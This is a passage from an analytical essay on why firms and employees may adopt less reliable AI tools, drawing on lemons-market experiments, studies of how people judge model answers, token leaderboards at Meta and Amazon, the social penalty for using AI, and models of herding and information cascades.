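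The accuracy scores had no significant effect on how often people delegated. In the combined results with and without scores, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. But people picked lemons less often in every condition when they had scores. Without scores, they picked lemons about as often as chance would predict. The table shows how much the scores helped. The middle columns follow from the experiment's settings.

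| Lemons among the ten systems | Systems with a high score | Good systems among those | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions, compared with no disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

With nine lemons, even a high-scoring system was a worse choice than a participant's own judgment, so the best policy was to delegate nothing. Participants still delegated about a third of their decisions. They overestimated the number of lemons when it was low and underestimated it when it was high, and their estimates barely improved with practice.

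Full disclosure added about three correct answers per ten decisions compared with no disclosure. But participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could see which system was right 90% of the time. They lost around 20% of their potential earnings as a result. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI may explain why participants didn't delegate more.

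This is rare direct evidence about how people select AI tools. It shows that even incomplete information about quality leads people to choose better tools, but hardly changes their willingness to use AI at all. The effect is probably not the same size in real purchases. A system that is right 15% of the time on a yes-or-no question is far worse than a coin toss, and real products differ much less in accuracy. The participants were also not professional buyers, and a firm usually keeps a tool for months instead of drawing a new one every round.

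The scores in the experiment also had a known error rate, whereas real sellers choose what to publish. In practice, as Erlei and colleagues point out, sellers publish favorable results and bury or complicate the rest. The major seller mentioned earlier, for example, kept its Vals AI results private. In theory, this choice need not matter if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, because the good ones will do so and buyers can take silence as a bad sign. Lecture notes from MIT present this "full disclosure principle" as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle.

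### Scores, brands and demonstrations

Without good reliability data, buyers have to use substitutes. An average benchmark score is the easiest to find, but two tools with similar averages can differ widely in consistency, as they did in *Humanity's First Exam*.

In Akerlof's account, a brand name helps buyers because a disappointed customer can punish the company by buying less from it in future. This works well for hotel chains, since guests notice a dirty room, but less well for AI, because a customer who never notices an error has no reason to buy less. A brand can also cover models of very different quality, as it did in the same exam.

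Demonstrations show that a tool can do a task, but not how often it succeeds. A seller who records five attempts by an agent that fails half the time has a 97% chance of getting at least one success to show.

### Judging a tool by its answers

Many users judge a tool's answers by whether they sound right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well this works. In their main experiments, 301 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

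The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. People reading the models' normal explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which the readers couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore left out useful information, available inside the models, about which answers to doubt.

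People were more confident in AI answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". A buyer comparing two tools by reading their answers may therefore prefer the wordier one for no good reason.

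Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions. This finding is less secure, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to better performance would expect too much. The results on discrimination and length don't depend on expectations in this way, but the models are now old and the participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. People judging answers in their own field should do better.

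Clearer wording can help. When the researchers looked only at explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But users may not think better of a tool for admitting doubt. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people correct answers and hallucinations, and most groups also saw refusals to answer. People were most satisfied with correct answers, less with hallucinations and least with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. When a tool sometimes refused, they did not rate the answers it did give as any more accurate.

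A refusal is like tool B's flagged errors in the invoice example, so a firm that picks its tools by user satisfaction could reject the more dependable one. But Nahar and colleagues asked people to rate answers to general questions without having to act on them. Someone who has to bear the consequences of a wrong answer might value a refusal more.

### Unchecked work

Errors stay hidden longer if nobody looks for them. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. A University of Melbourne team ran the survey independently between November 2024 and January 2025, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund it. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% had at some point relied on its output without evaluating it, including 24% who did so only rarely and 42% who did so sometimes or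 more often. About half said they regularly engaged critically with AI, for example by verifying its output.

In one survey, employees who trusted AI more were less likely to examine its output critically, even after the researchers accounted for their knowledge of AI and other factors. The people who most overrate a tool may therefore be the least likely to see evidence against it. The survey can't establish which came first, since people who never check a tool's output may come to trust it because they see no errors.

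Among employees with AI training, 53% regularly engaged critically with AI, compared with 40% of those without it. But the trained employees also reported more complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). This second difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often employees used AI.

The survey covered how people use AI, so it doesn't show which tools they chose or whether better ones were available. Leaving some of the work unchecked may also have been sensible, since a rough internal note needs little checking. Of the employees surveyed, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work due to AI. Many users evidently know that their tools make errors, but it is much harder for them to know how often, or whether another tool would make fewer.

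### Telling ignorance from status

Ignorance alone can produce poor choices. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people chose anonymously, for money, among systems that carried no prestige. When they had no information about quality, they picked low-quality systems about as often as chance would predict. In firms, status may also matter, because colleagues and customers can often see which tool a manager has bought, and the manager may care what they think.

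If buyers choose less reliable AI because they don't know which tool is dependable, good evidence should lead them to switch, whether or not others can see their choice. If they choose it for status, their choice should depend on who can see it, and we should expect some buyers to keep the prestigious tool even when they know it fails more often.

An experiment could test both explanations at once. Researchers would give half of a group of managers the results of a reliability test on their own firm's work. They would then tell half of the managers with results, and half of those without, that colleagues would see which tool they chose. If managers who had the results chose the less dependable tool more often when colleagues could see the choice, ignorance couldn't explain the difference. The researchers would also need to ask managers how often they expected each tool to fail, because a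 manager who doesn't believe the results is still, in effect, uninformed.

Managers without test results may prefer a famous brand because they think it signals quality or because they want the prestige, so their preference alone would not show whether missing information explains their choice. Offering them a free and trustworthy reliability test before they sign a contract would reveal more. A buyer who lacks only information should welcome the test, and one who turns it down probably has some other reason for the choice.

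## Status and being seen to use the newest AI

A buyer who turns down free evidence about reliability may care more about how the purchase looks to others. A manager who brings in the most talked-about AI system can win admiration from colleagues, investors and the press, even if the new system makes more mistakes than the old one. Research on earlier business fashions gives fairly good evidence that companies and their leaders gain from being seen to adopt what is fashionable. There is much less evidence that this leads anyone to choose a less reliable AI tool.

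### Conspicuous consumption and similar motives

Conspicuous consumption means buying or using something for the status it brings when others see it. The American economist Thorstein Veblen introduced the term in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). Patsiaouras and Fitchett recount in *The evolution of conspicuous consumption* that Veblen thought people once earned honor through war and hunting, and later through wealth. Neighbors can't admire wealth they don't see, so its owners display it through goods. Refined manners can also display wealth, because learning them takes time that a working person can't spare.

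Many economists resisted Veblen's idea. John Cummings complained in an 1899 review that Veblen reduced all human judgment to envious comparison, though he later wondered how he "could have been so blind". His complaint still matters because almost any purchase might impress somebody. A status explanation is therefore useful only if it also predicts when people will not buy.

In 1950 another economist, Harvey Leibenstein, distinguished Veblen's idea from two similar ones. In a bandwagon effect, people want a product more because others have it. In a snob effect, they want it less for the same reason. In what Leibenstein called a Veblen effect, they want it more because other people believe it is expensive. Suppose a law firm buys a costly AI system and all its rivals then do the same. A bandwagon buyer would be pleased, a snob would look for something rarer, and a Veblen buyer would mind only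 if the price fell. A manager who copies rivals to avoid being the only one who fails has a different motive, because he or she wants safety rather than admiration.

Display can also carry information about ability. In economics, a costly signal is an action that is easier for people who have some hidden quality than for people who lack it. Suppose a difficult programming exam takes a skilled engineer 20 hours of study and an unskilled one 100 hours, and passing it brings a promotion worth 50 hours of effort. Only skilled engineers will bother, so the certificate is evidence of skill. Setting an AI agent to run overnight takes either engineer a few minutes, and the employer pays the bill. Heavy use of AI is therefore a poor signal of skill unless somebody checks the agent's output.

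### What a status explanation requires

Status can explain why someone uses a tool only if other people see them using it and think better of them for it, whether or not the tool works well. If people admire only good results, the user has an ordinary reason to pick a tool that works. A clerk who totals expenses with Excel's AI function probably gains no standing, since hardly anyone looks at which function is in the cell. A chief executive who announces an AI program to investors could gain standing before anyone knows whether the program works.

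Status can explain why someone picks a less reliable tool only if that tool brings more standing than the dependable one. The difference can be small if the person choosing bears little of the cost. Suppose a dependable tool saves a firm $100,000 a year, while a more prestigious one makes more errors and saves $60,000. The manager choosing between them gets 5% of the savings as a bonus, which is $5,000 for the dependable tool and $3,000 for the other. If the added prestige is worth more than $2,000 a year to the manager, the manager is better off picking the less reliable tool, and the firm saves $40,000 less each year.

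### Whether companies gain from following fashion

The best tests of this idea on companies are older than today's AI. In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) studied 100 of the largest American industrial companies in the first half of the 1990s. Managers were then enthusiastic about work teams, employee empowerment and total quality management, a company-wide program for finding and removing the causes of defects. Staw and Epstein counted press articles that linked each company with these techniques. They also used other researchers' interviews with senior managers, which indicated that 36 of the 100 companies had seriously tried to put total quality management into practice. They measured reputation with *Fortune* magazine's yearly survey, in which executives, outside directors and financial analysts rate companies in industries they know.

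The techniques were not associated with better financial results. Companies with a larger share of their 1994 press coverage devoted to the techniques had lower returns in 1995, but the researchers found no effect on changes in returns over three, four or five years.

Between 1991 and 1995, companies that had implemented total quality management gained about 0.35 points in the *Fortune* reputation survey compared with similar companies that had not. This was a moderate gain, since the average score was 6.67 and the standard deviation was 0.88. Press coverage had a smaller effect, roughly 0.15 points for a company with coverage one standard deviation above the average. Coverage predicted reputation even after Staw and Epstein accounted for whether a company had implemented the program, which suggests that being known for it brought a separate benefit.

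The raters saw these companies as more innovative and better managed, but not as financially sounder or better at using their assets. They rated the companies higher on qualities that are hard to check from outside. Financial analysts responded much as executives did, although analysts' job is to predict earnings.

Chief executives also received higher salaries and bonuses when the press linked their companies with the techniques, regardless of how the companies performed. Their long-term pay, such as stock options, did not rise. Staw and Epstein suggest this is because companies usually tie long-term pay to results. If so, boards can limit executives' personal reward for following fashion by tying more of their pay to results.

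#### Fashions in information technology

Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, reports a similar study on a subject closer to AI. An IT fashion is a widely shared but temporary belief that an information technology is new, efficient and used by leading organizations. The study followed 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists between 1994 and 2003. It covered eight technologies that were fashionable at some point, including e-commerce, data warehouses and customer relationship management software.

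When the number of articles linking a company with a rising technology went up by 1%, the company's reputation score was 0.52% higher the next year, and its chief executive's salary and bonus were about 0.27% higher. The reputation gain appeared even if the company had not invested in the technology. Among companies that did invest, each additional $1 million was associated with 0.66 more points of reputation on a scale of 1 to 10, and with about $45,000 more in pay for the chief executive regardless of company performance. The reputation estimate can apply only to small differences in spending, because an extra $14 million would imply a gain larger than the whole scale. Technologies that were past their peak in press coverage brought no gain in reputation, so companies seem to have been rewarded for being current.

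Press mentions alone made no difference to financial returns. Companies that invested more than their peers had lower returns in the following year but higher returns by the third.

The later improvement shows that a purchase made for status can still turn out well. A company might install a system to look modern, go through a disruptive year, and end up ahead of rivals that held back. Anyone who judged the purchase after 12 months would have called it a waste. Poor early returns on AI likewise don't prove that a firm's investment will fail. Wang notes that most of the eight technologies became a normal part of work, whereas many companies dropped total quality management once it went out of fashion. AI could follow either path. Even if investment paid off on average, some companies may have bought a worse product than they could have.

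These findings are correlations, although both studies measured coverage or investment before reputation, and Staw and Epstein also accounted for each company's earlier reputation. This makes it less likely that admired companies simply attracted more articles. But an ambitious chief executive might buy fashionable systems, court the press and negotiate higher pay, without any one of these causing the others. Similarly, returns may have risen later because companies that could withstand a bad year had better prospects from the start.

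Staw and Epstein also could not tell whether executives followed fashion to gain reputation and pay or only received them afterward. Both studies are about adoption, and Wang's spending figures also bear on how heavily companies adopted. Neither study covers how companies chose among products, such as whether a company that wanted a data warehouse bought the most dependable one.

### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

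In early 2026, some American technology companies began to treat heavy use of AI as a sign of a good employee. They measured this use in tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes. A token averages about three quarters of a word, and companies generally pay for AI by the token. Employees called competing to use more tokens "tokenmaxxing".

Executives encouraged heavy AI use. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, saying that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that run much of the world's AI, so Huang had a commercial interest in encouraging this use.

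An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It tracked more than 85,000 employees and showed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". In one 30-day period, employees used more than 60 trillion tokens. The top user accounted for 281 billion, which Munis calculates could have cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The news outlet The Information revealed the leaderboard in April 2026 and described tokenmaxxing as Silicon Valley's "newest form of conspicuous consumption".

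Engineers at Meta described poor results to Gergely in *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers. They said some of the leaderboard's top users produced throwaway work, and one said that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some service failures. Another suspected that Meta wanted the extra usage as training data for its own coding model. This is speculation, and an employee had set up the leaderboard independently, which counts somewhat against it.

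The leaderboard came down two days after the news broke. According to a notice on the page, it was removed because someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta said the employee had removed it without being asked.

Some Amazon employees gave needless jobs to MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, to raise their token counts, the Financial Times reported in May 2026 in *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and had begun to track tokens on internal leaderboards. The company told staff the counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching the counts anyway.

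Amazon's internal AI leaderboard, KiroRank, was named after Kiro, the in-house coding tool the company had urged its engineers to use. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that heavy users earned internal badges. One employee automated prompts unrelated to real work and called this "the most fun I've had at work".

Amazon closed KiroRank on May 29 and told Fortune (2026) that it had been a trial version used by only some employees. The internal announcement said that the ranking had met its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost, and some admitted that they had cheated. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," and said that the ranking had led people to inflate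 their usage and had cost Amazon money.

These contests fit the status explanation well. Colleagues could see the scores, and high users received titles, badges and praise from executives. The rewards were based on token counts, which measure how much people use AI rather than what they accomplish with it. An agent that needs five attempts at a task will usually use more tokens than one that succeeds the first time, so a token ranking can favor people who use less reliable agents.

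Employees also had motives other than status. One of the Amazon employees who cheated did so after management told them they weren't using AI enough. At Salesforce, a business software company, an engineer told Gergely that many developers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed to spend slightly more than the average. People who want to stand out would aim higher, so this looks more like a wish to fit in.

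The contests show that people used more AI when others could see how much they used, but not that anyone picked a less reliable model. At Meta, the leaderboard's name suggests the opposite, since Gizmodo describes Claude as the favorite model for AI-written code at the time and says Meta's own models had fallen behind.

The fashion for heavy AI use was also brief. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting their employees' use of AI. Uber had spent its token budget for the year in four months. This suggests that companies stop rewarding conspicuous AI use once they can easily see what it costs. The harm from unreliable work is harder to see than a bill, so companies may take longer to respond to it.

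### The case for the contests

The main defense of usage contests is that people seldom change how they work without a push. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, makes this point in Roytburg (2026), *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, although he also worries about the behavior these incentives produce. An employee who tries an AI tool only to climb a ranking may still find a good use for it.

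*Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), written for DORA, a Google research program on software development, sets out the arguments for and against tokenmaxxing. About 30% of the developers in a DORA survey had little or no trust in AI output, and a leaderboard of AI use gives such people a low-stakes reason to experiment. It can also reveal who has found effective methods and could teach them to others. Some executives treat heavy use as a sign of productivity. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive.

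Conaway objects that a number stops being a good guide to work once people aim for the number itself. Developers have run agents on nonsense projects to keep up their scores, and some have kept their best methods secret from competing colleagues. This secrecy is especially damaging to the defense, since a contest that makes people hide what they have learned works against its own purpose. Conaway concludes that the drawbacks largely outweigh the benefits. Bosworth's example doesn't settle the matter, because a very productive engineer may use many tokens without being productive because of them.

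Shopify, which makes software for online shops, is a more favorable case. It built a token leaderboard in 2025 and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that he talks to the highest spenders to find out what they are building. Shopify also automatically cuts off an agent if its spending jumps within a day, and these cutoffs have exposed faults in the company's systems.

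Thawar's conversations make a high score a costly signal of skill, because an engineer who has wasted tokens will find the meeting embarrassing, while one who has built something useful will enjoy it. The conversations also give the company a way to learn from its trials, without which spending on any unproven tool is hard to justify. However, the evidence for Shopify's success comes from its own head of engineering, and no outside comparison supports it.

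### When using AI lowers a person's standing

Experiments mostly find that colleagues think less of someone who uses AI, so showing off AI use may lower an employee's status. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people in total. People who used AI at work expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and others did see them that way.

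In an earlier presentation of the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than employees who got help from other sources or had no help at all. The comparison with other kinds of help shows that the penalty isn't just for needing assistance. In a hiring task with real rewards, participants who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did.

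The penalty also appears among technical workers. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers assessed the same piece of code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested whether people change their behavior to avoid this judgment. Almog hired 450 freelancers to categorize images. They gave a first answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would assess them, and the best performers could return for double the pay. The specialist saw only each worker's accuracy in one group, but in another also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.

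Workers switched on 30.5% of images when the specialist could not see them do so and on 26.2% when the specialist could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI help. Telling them that the specialist already knew of their good record made no difference.

The workers seem to have worried most about appearing unsure of their own judgment. After the task, each chose one quality for the employer to praise in public feedback on their profile. More than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgment when the feedback would also reveal whether their AI use was above or below average. They had reason to fear a penalty. When Almog later had returning workers rate one another, the raters marked a person down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations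 than for making one mistake, even though the raters' own pay depended on picking an accurate partner.

This experiment is direct evidence that visibility can lead people to make worse choices. The workers relied too little on a helpful AI because somebody was watching, which is the opposite of the leaderboards' effect. Like the leaderboards, the experiment concerns how much people use AI rather than which AI they choose, since everyone had the same one.

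Using AI can raise an engineer's standing with some observers and lower it with others, probably because they want to find out different things. An executive reading a usage ranking wants to know who has taken up the new technology, and a high score shows this. For a colleague or employer judging someone's skill, AI help makes good work weaker evidence of the person's own ability.

The software company Atlassian found that employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who disclosed using AI, even when the work was of the same quality. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), which reviews this result, notes that an organization's attitude to AI can change the size of the penalty. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people judged the use of AI harshly for personal messages and much less so for writing code or organizing schedules,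 though the 9% penalty among engineers shows that technical work isn't exempt.

Both the prestige and the penalty of using AI may fade as it becomes ordinary. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how employees react to coworkers who perform well with AI, argues that knowing who uses AI tells observers less once nearly everyone does, and that observers also respond to the results of the work. In offices where nearly everyone already uses AI, using it would no longer be a good way to show off.

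For now, some employees hide their AI use to avoid the penalty for it, according to the Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*. People who hide a tool can't be using it to impress their colleagues, so status is a poor explanation for why they use it, however reliable it is.

### Status and the choice of tool

The desire for status probably leads few buyers to choose an unreliable AI model. The most prestigious model is usually the newest or most capable, and in the Princeton tests described earlier, the six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable. Buyers who want to impress others are more likely to waste money. In *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026), Bain & Company consultant Jue Wang said many companies used Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models, for everything, including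 emails. This is evidence of how companies choose models, but it is one consultant's impression, and habit could explain it as easily as status. Using an expensive model for emails also isn't an unreliable choice if it writes them well.

The risk is greater when the dependable alternative isn't AI, because employees don't earn titles for consulting a manual. An engineer at Microsoft, which also tracked AI use on internal dashboards, told Gergely about asking an AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, although the AI took about ten times as long. The engineer also described giving an agent work that would have been much faster to do by hand, and watching it fail.

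This engineer knew a better option was available but didn't use it because the dashboards showed who used AI and how much. It is a clear case of the puzzle, though it rests on a single anonymous account. The engineer, who was fairly new at Microsoft and worried about keeping the job, wanted to avoid being seen to use too little AI, not to win admiration or top the ranking.

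## Fear of appearing behind competitors

Company leaders can share the Microsoft engineer's worry that others will think they are doing too little with AI. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, one participant said of AI, "if you're not using it, you're gonna die." Another thought that avoiding AI could immediately make their company less competitive. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption Among Bangladeshi Journalists* (2025) found a similar fear among journalists, who felt they had to adopt AI because competitors and colleagues abroad were doing so.

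People often call this "fear of missing out", a phrase that covers several reasons for copying competitors. A firm may copy them because it doesn't know what to do, or because it treats their choices as evidence that a tool works. Its managers may fear taking the blame alone if a different choice fails. The firm may also really lose customers if it adopts AI late. All of these can explain why a firm adopts AI, but only some can also explain why it picks an unreliable tool.

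### Imitation under uncertainty

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, argues that organizations in the same field become alike partly through imitation, which it calls mimetic isomorphism. When an organization has vague goals or doesn't understand a technology well, it models itself on others that it regards as successful or legitimate. One example is the rush by American companies to copy Japanese quality circles, in which small groups of workers meet to solve production problems. Copying them showed that a company was at least trying to improve.

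A hospital whose managers can't say what they want from AI might buy the system that a famous hospital uses. This gives them an answer when the board asks what they are doing about AI. But the famous hospital may keep its records differently or have more staff to check the system's output, so a system that is dependable there could be unreliable in the hospital that copies it.

Copying competitors for fear of appearing behind differs from buying for status because the imitator wants to look normal rather than ahead. The imitator also doesn't need to work out what a famous hospital's choice of an AI tool indicates about the tool's quality.

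### Information cascades

Copying can also be a sensible way to learn. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide one after another and can see what earlier people did, but not what they knew. An informational cascade begins when a person does best to follow the others regardless of his or her own evidence.

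Suppose an AI tool is equally likely to be good or bad for a certain job. Each firm tests it privately, and each test gives the right result 70% of the time.

The first firm has only its own test result, and it adopts the tool if that result is good. The second firm can then infer that the first firm's test went well. If its own test also goes well, it adopts too. If its own test goes badly, the two results cancel out, and in the model the firm has a 50% chance of adopting.

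Now suppose the second firm adopts and the third firm's test goes badly. The first firm's good result cancels the third firm's bad one, which leaves the second firm's adoption as the only remaining evidence. If the tool is good, the second firm had an 85% chance of adopting it: 70% from a good test, plus half of the other 30% from the coin toss. If the tool is bad, the chance was 65%, or 30% plus half of 70%. For the third firm, the chance that the tool is good is therefore:

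0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65) ≈ 57%

The third firm is better off adopting the tool, even though its own test went badly. The fourth firm knows that the third would have adopted whatever its test showed, so it learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position. A hundred firms could end up using the tool because of one or two good tests.

With tests of this accuracy, the first two firms have a 79% chance of starting a cascade, either toward the tool or away from it. The chance that firms eventually settle on the right choice is p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)), where p is the accuracy of each test, or about 75% here. About one cascade in four is therefore wrong, and following the crowd is hardly better than trusting a single test. If 11 firms shared their results and followed the majority, they would be right 92% of the time.

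Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the model also applies to a choice between any two actions. The model can therefore describe how firms choose between two AI tools, as well as whether they adopt AI at all.

Cascades are also easy to break because they rest on little evidence. Suppose a trade magazine publishes its own test, also 70% accurate, and the tool does badly. A firm whose private test also went badly would now put the chance that the tool is good at 36% and reject it, even if a hundred firms already use it. Firms would again act on their own results, so later firms could learn from their choices.

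One objection to the herding model is that firms can usually choose how much to buy. A firm with weak evidence can buy 20 licenses and one with strong evidence 2,000, so others could judge the evidence from the size of the purchase. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, accept that this removes herds from the basic model, but argue that herds return once investors can choose when to act instead of taking fixed turns. The objection is also weaker if rivals learn only that a company "uses AI", since a press release about 20 licenses can look much like one about 2,000.

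### Reputational herding

Managers may also copy one another to protect their careers. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers sometimes mimic other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This is inefficient for society but can be rational for managers who worry about their reputation in the job market.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Each is either "smart" or "dumb", but neither knows which. Smart managers get useful information about the investment, while dumb ones get noise. Employers judge each manager's ability by what both managers chose and how the investment turned out. Scharfstein and Stein assume that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. Managers who make different choices therefore look less able, and those who fail together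 can blame bad luck that would have misled even smart managers.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that herding doesn't depend on these shared mistakes except in a special case. If employers already expect an investment to succeed, a manager who acts on private doubts will probably look dumb. They also showed that reputational herding and cascades can each occur without the other. In the simplest case, with two decision makers, a second firm that copies to learn makes good use of all available information, but a second manager who copies for reputation may invest even when the investment loses money on average.

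An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen with AI. All of a manager's rivals have adopted a tool. If the manager adopts it too and it fails, the harm to the manager's reputation is 1. If the manager doesn't adopt it and it succeeds for the rivals, the harm is 5. The other two outcomes do no harm. If p is the chance of success, the expected harm is 1 − p from adopting and 5p from not adopting, so adopting is better for the manager whenever p is above 1/6.

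The firm may need much better odds than the manager does. If success would earn the firm $100,000 and failure would cost it the same amount, it should adopt only if p, the chance of success, is above 50%. At 30%, the manager still adopts, because the manager's expected harm is 0.7 with adoption and 1.5 without it, but the firm loses $40,000 on average.

The same motive can hold firms back. If no rival has adopted the tool, a manager might lose 5 by adopting it and failing alone, but only 1 by missing a success that everyone else also missed. The manager would then adopt only if p, the chance of success, were above about 83%. A manager who thinks the tool has an even chance of success would therefore follow rivals, whether they adopt it or stay out.

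Reputational herding can also affect which tool a manager selects. Similar reasoning underlies the old saying in corporate computing that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. Suppose a popular tool has a 20% chance of failing and a little-known one has a 10% chance, but a failure does the manager 1 unit of harm with the popular tool and 5 units with the little-known one. The expected harm is then 0.2 for the popular tool and 0.5 for the other, so the manager picks the tool that fails twice as often. The little-known tool would need a failure rate below 4% to be the safer choice for the manager.

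### When being late costs money

The fear of falling behind is sometimes justified, because a rival that moves first can take customers that a latecomer can't easily win back, a danger known as pre-emption. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) divides theories of imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, firms follow others that seem to know more. In rivalry-based theories, they imitate competitors to keep up with them or to limit competition.

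Suppose a rival uses AI to send price quotes within an hour, and a firm loses $20,000 a month because its own quotes take two days. A dependable tool will be ready in six months, but waiting for it would cost the firm $120,000. A less reliable tool is available now, and its errors would cost $12,000 a month, or $72,000 over the six months. Even if switching tools later costs $30,000, the firm saves $18,000 by starting now with the less reliable one.

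A rival's head start can justify choosing the less reliable tool only if the dependable one isn't ready yet. If a firm could buy either tool today, the head start would be a reason to buy quickly, but not to buy the worse one.

Studies of other industries suggest that firms copy each other for more than one reason. In Japan, soft-drink companies often launch similar products at about the same time and duplicate each other's product lines much more than American companies do. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* used these launches to test whether rivalry or information drives imitation, and found support for both. Machokoto and colleagues found that companies spend more on research and development when similar companies do. Neither study covers how firms choose tools.

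### What executives report

The most direct figures on fear of falling behind in technology come from an IBM (2025) survey of 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries, conducted with Oxford Economics between February and April 2025. In the survey, 64% said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology. At least 27% therefore reported investing early without thinking it better to be fast and wrong, which suggests that many act against their own judgment.

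The 64% figure covers "some technologies", not just AI. It also does not separate the reasons for copying, because a chief executive who fears losing customers would give the same answer as one who fears looking foolish.

The executives also reported that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the previous few years, and that 16% had spread across the whole company. The survey didn't compare hurried projects with careful ones, so it doesn't show that fear caused the disappointing results. Expectations may also have been too high. In addition, 65% of the executives said their organization was choosing AI uses based on return on investment, which suggests they weren't acting out of blind panic.

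IBM sells AI products and advice on how to use them, so it has an interest in companies' fear of falling behind. Its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote in the study's foreword that leaders who weren't using AI were "making a conscious business decision not to compete." Poor returns from AI are awkward for IBM, but they can also help it sell consulting.

The next year's survey, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), again covered 2,000 chief executives. Only 10% said that advanced AI was mainly driving growth. Two years earlier, 49% had expected it to do so by 2026, according to Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026). The comparison isn't exact, because "advanced AI" meant generative AI in the earlier question and AI agents in the later one. Nearly three quarters of the executives in 2026 still expected AI agents to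 be mainly driving growth by 2030, so the earlier disappointment evidently hadn't made them cautious.

In *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, Übellacker (2025) interviewed seven people who put AI into practice in organizations in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands, including consultants and heads of AI. One described the stress on a company that sees competitors publicly using AI when it doesn't "even have any prototype". Advisers and investors then ask what the company is doing about AI and how it plans to use it. The interviewee thought companies were mostly responding to this pressure instead of looking for good uses themselves. Another described a company that had been cautious until it began to worry that its competitors would act first.

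These accounts fit several explanations, since a competitor's public example can be evidence that AI works, a threat to sales, or a source of embarrassment in front of investors. The study was originally a master's thesis, and Übellacker found the participants through his own contacts and an online community of AI enthusiasts. The numbering of the quotations suggests that those about competitors come from only two of the seven participants. These quotations describe why companies start using AI, not why they prefer one product to another.

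### Companies that overstate their use of AI

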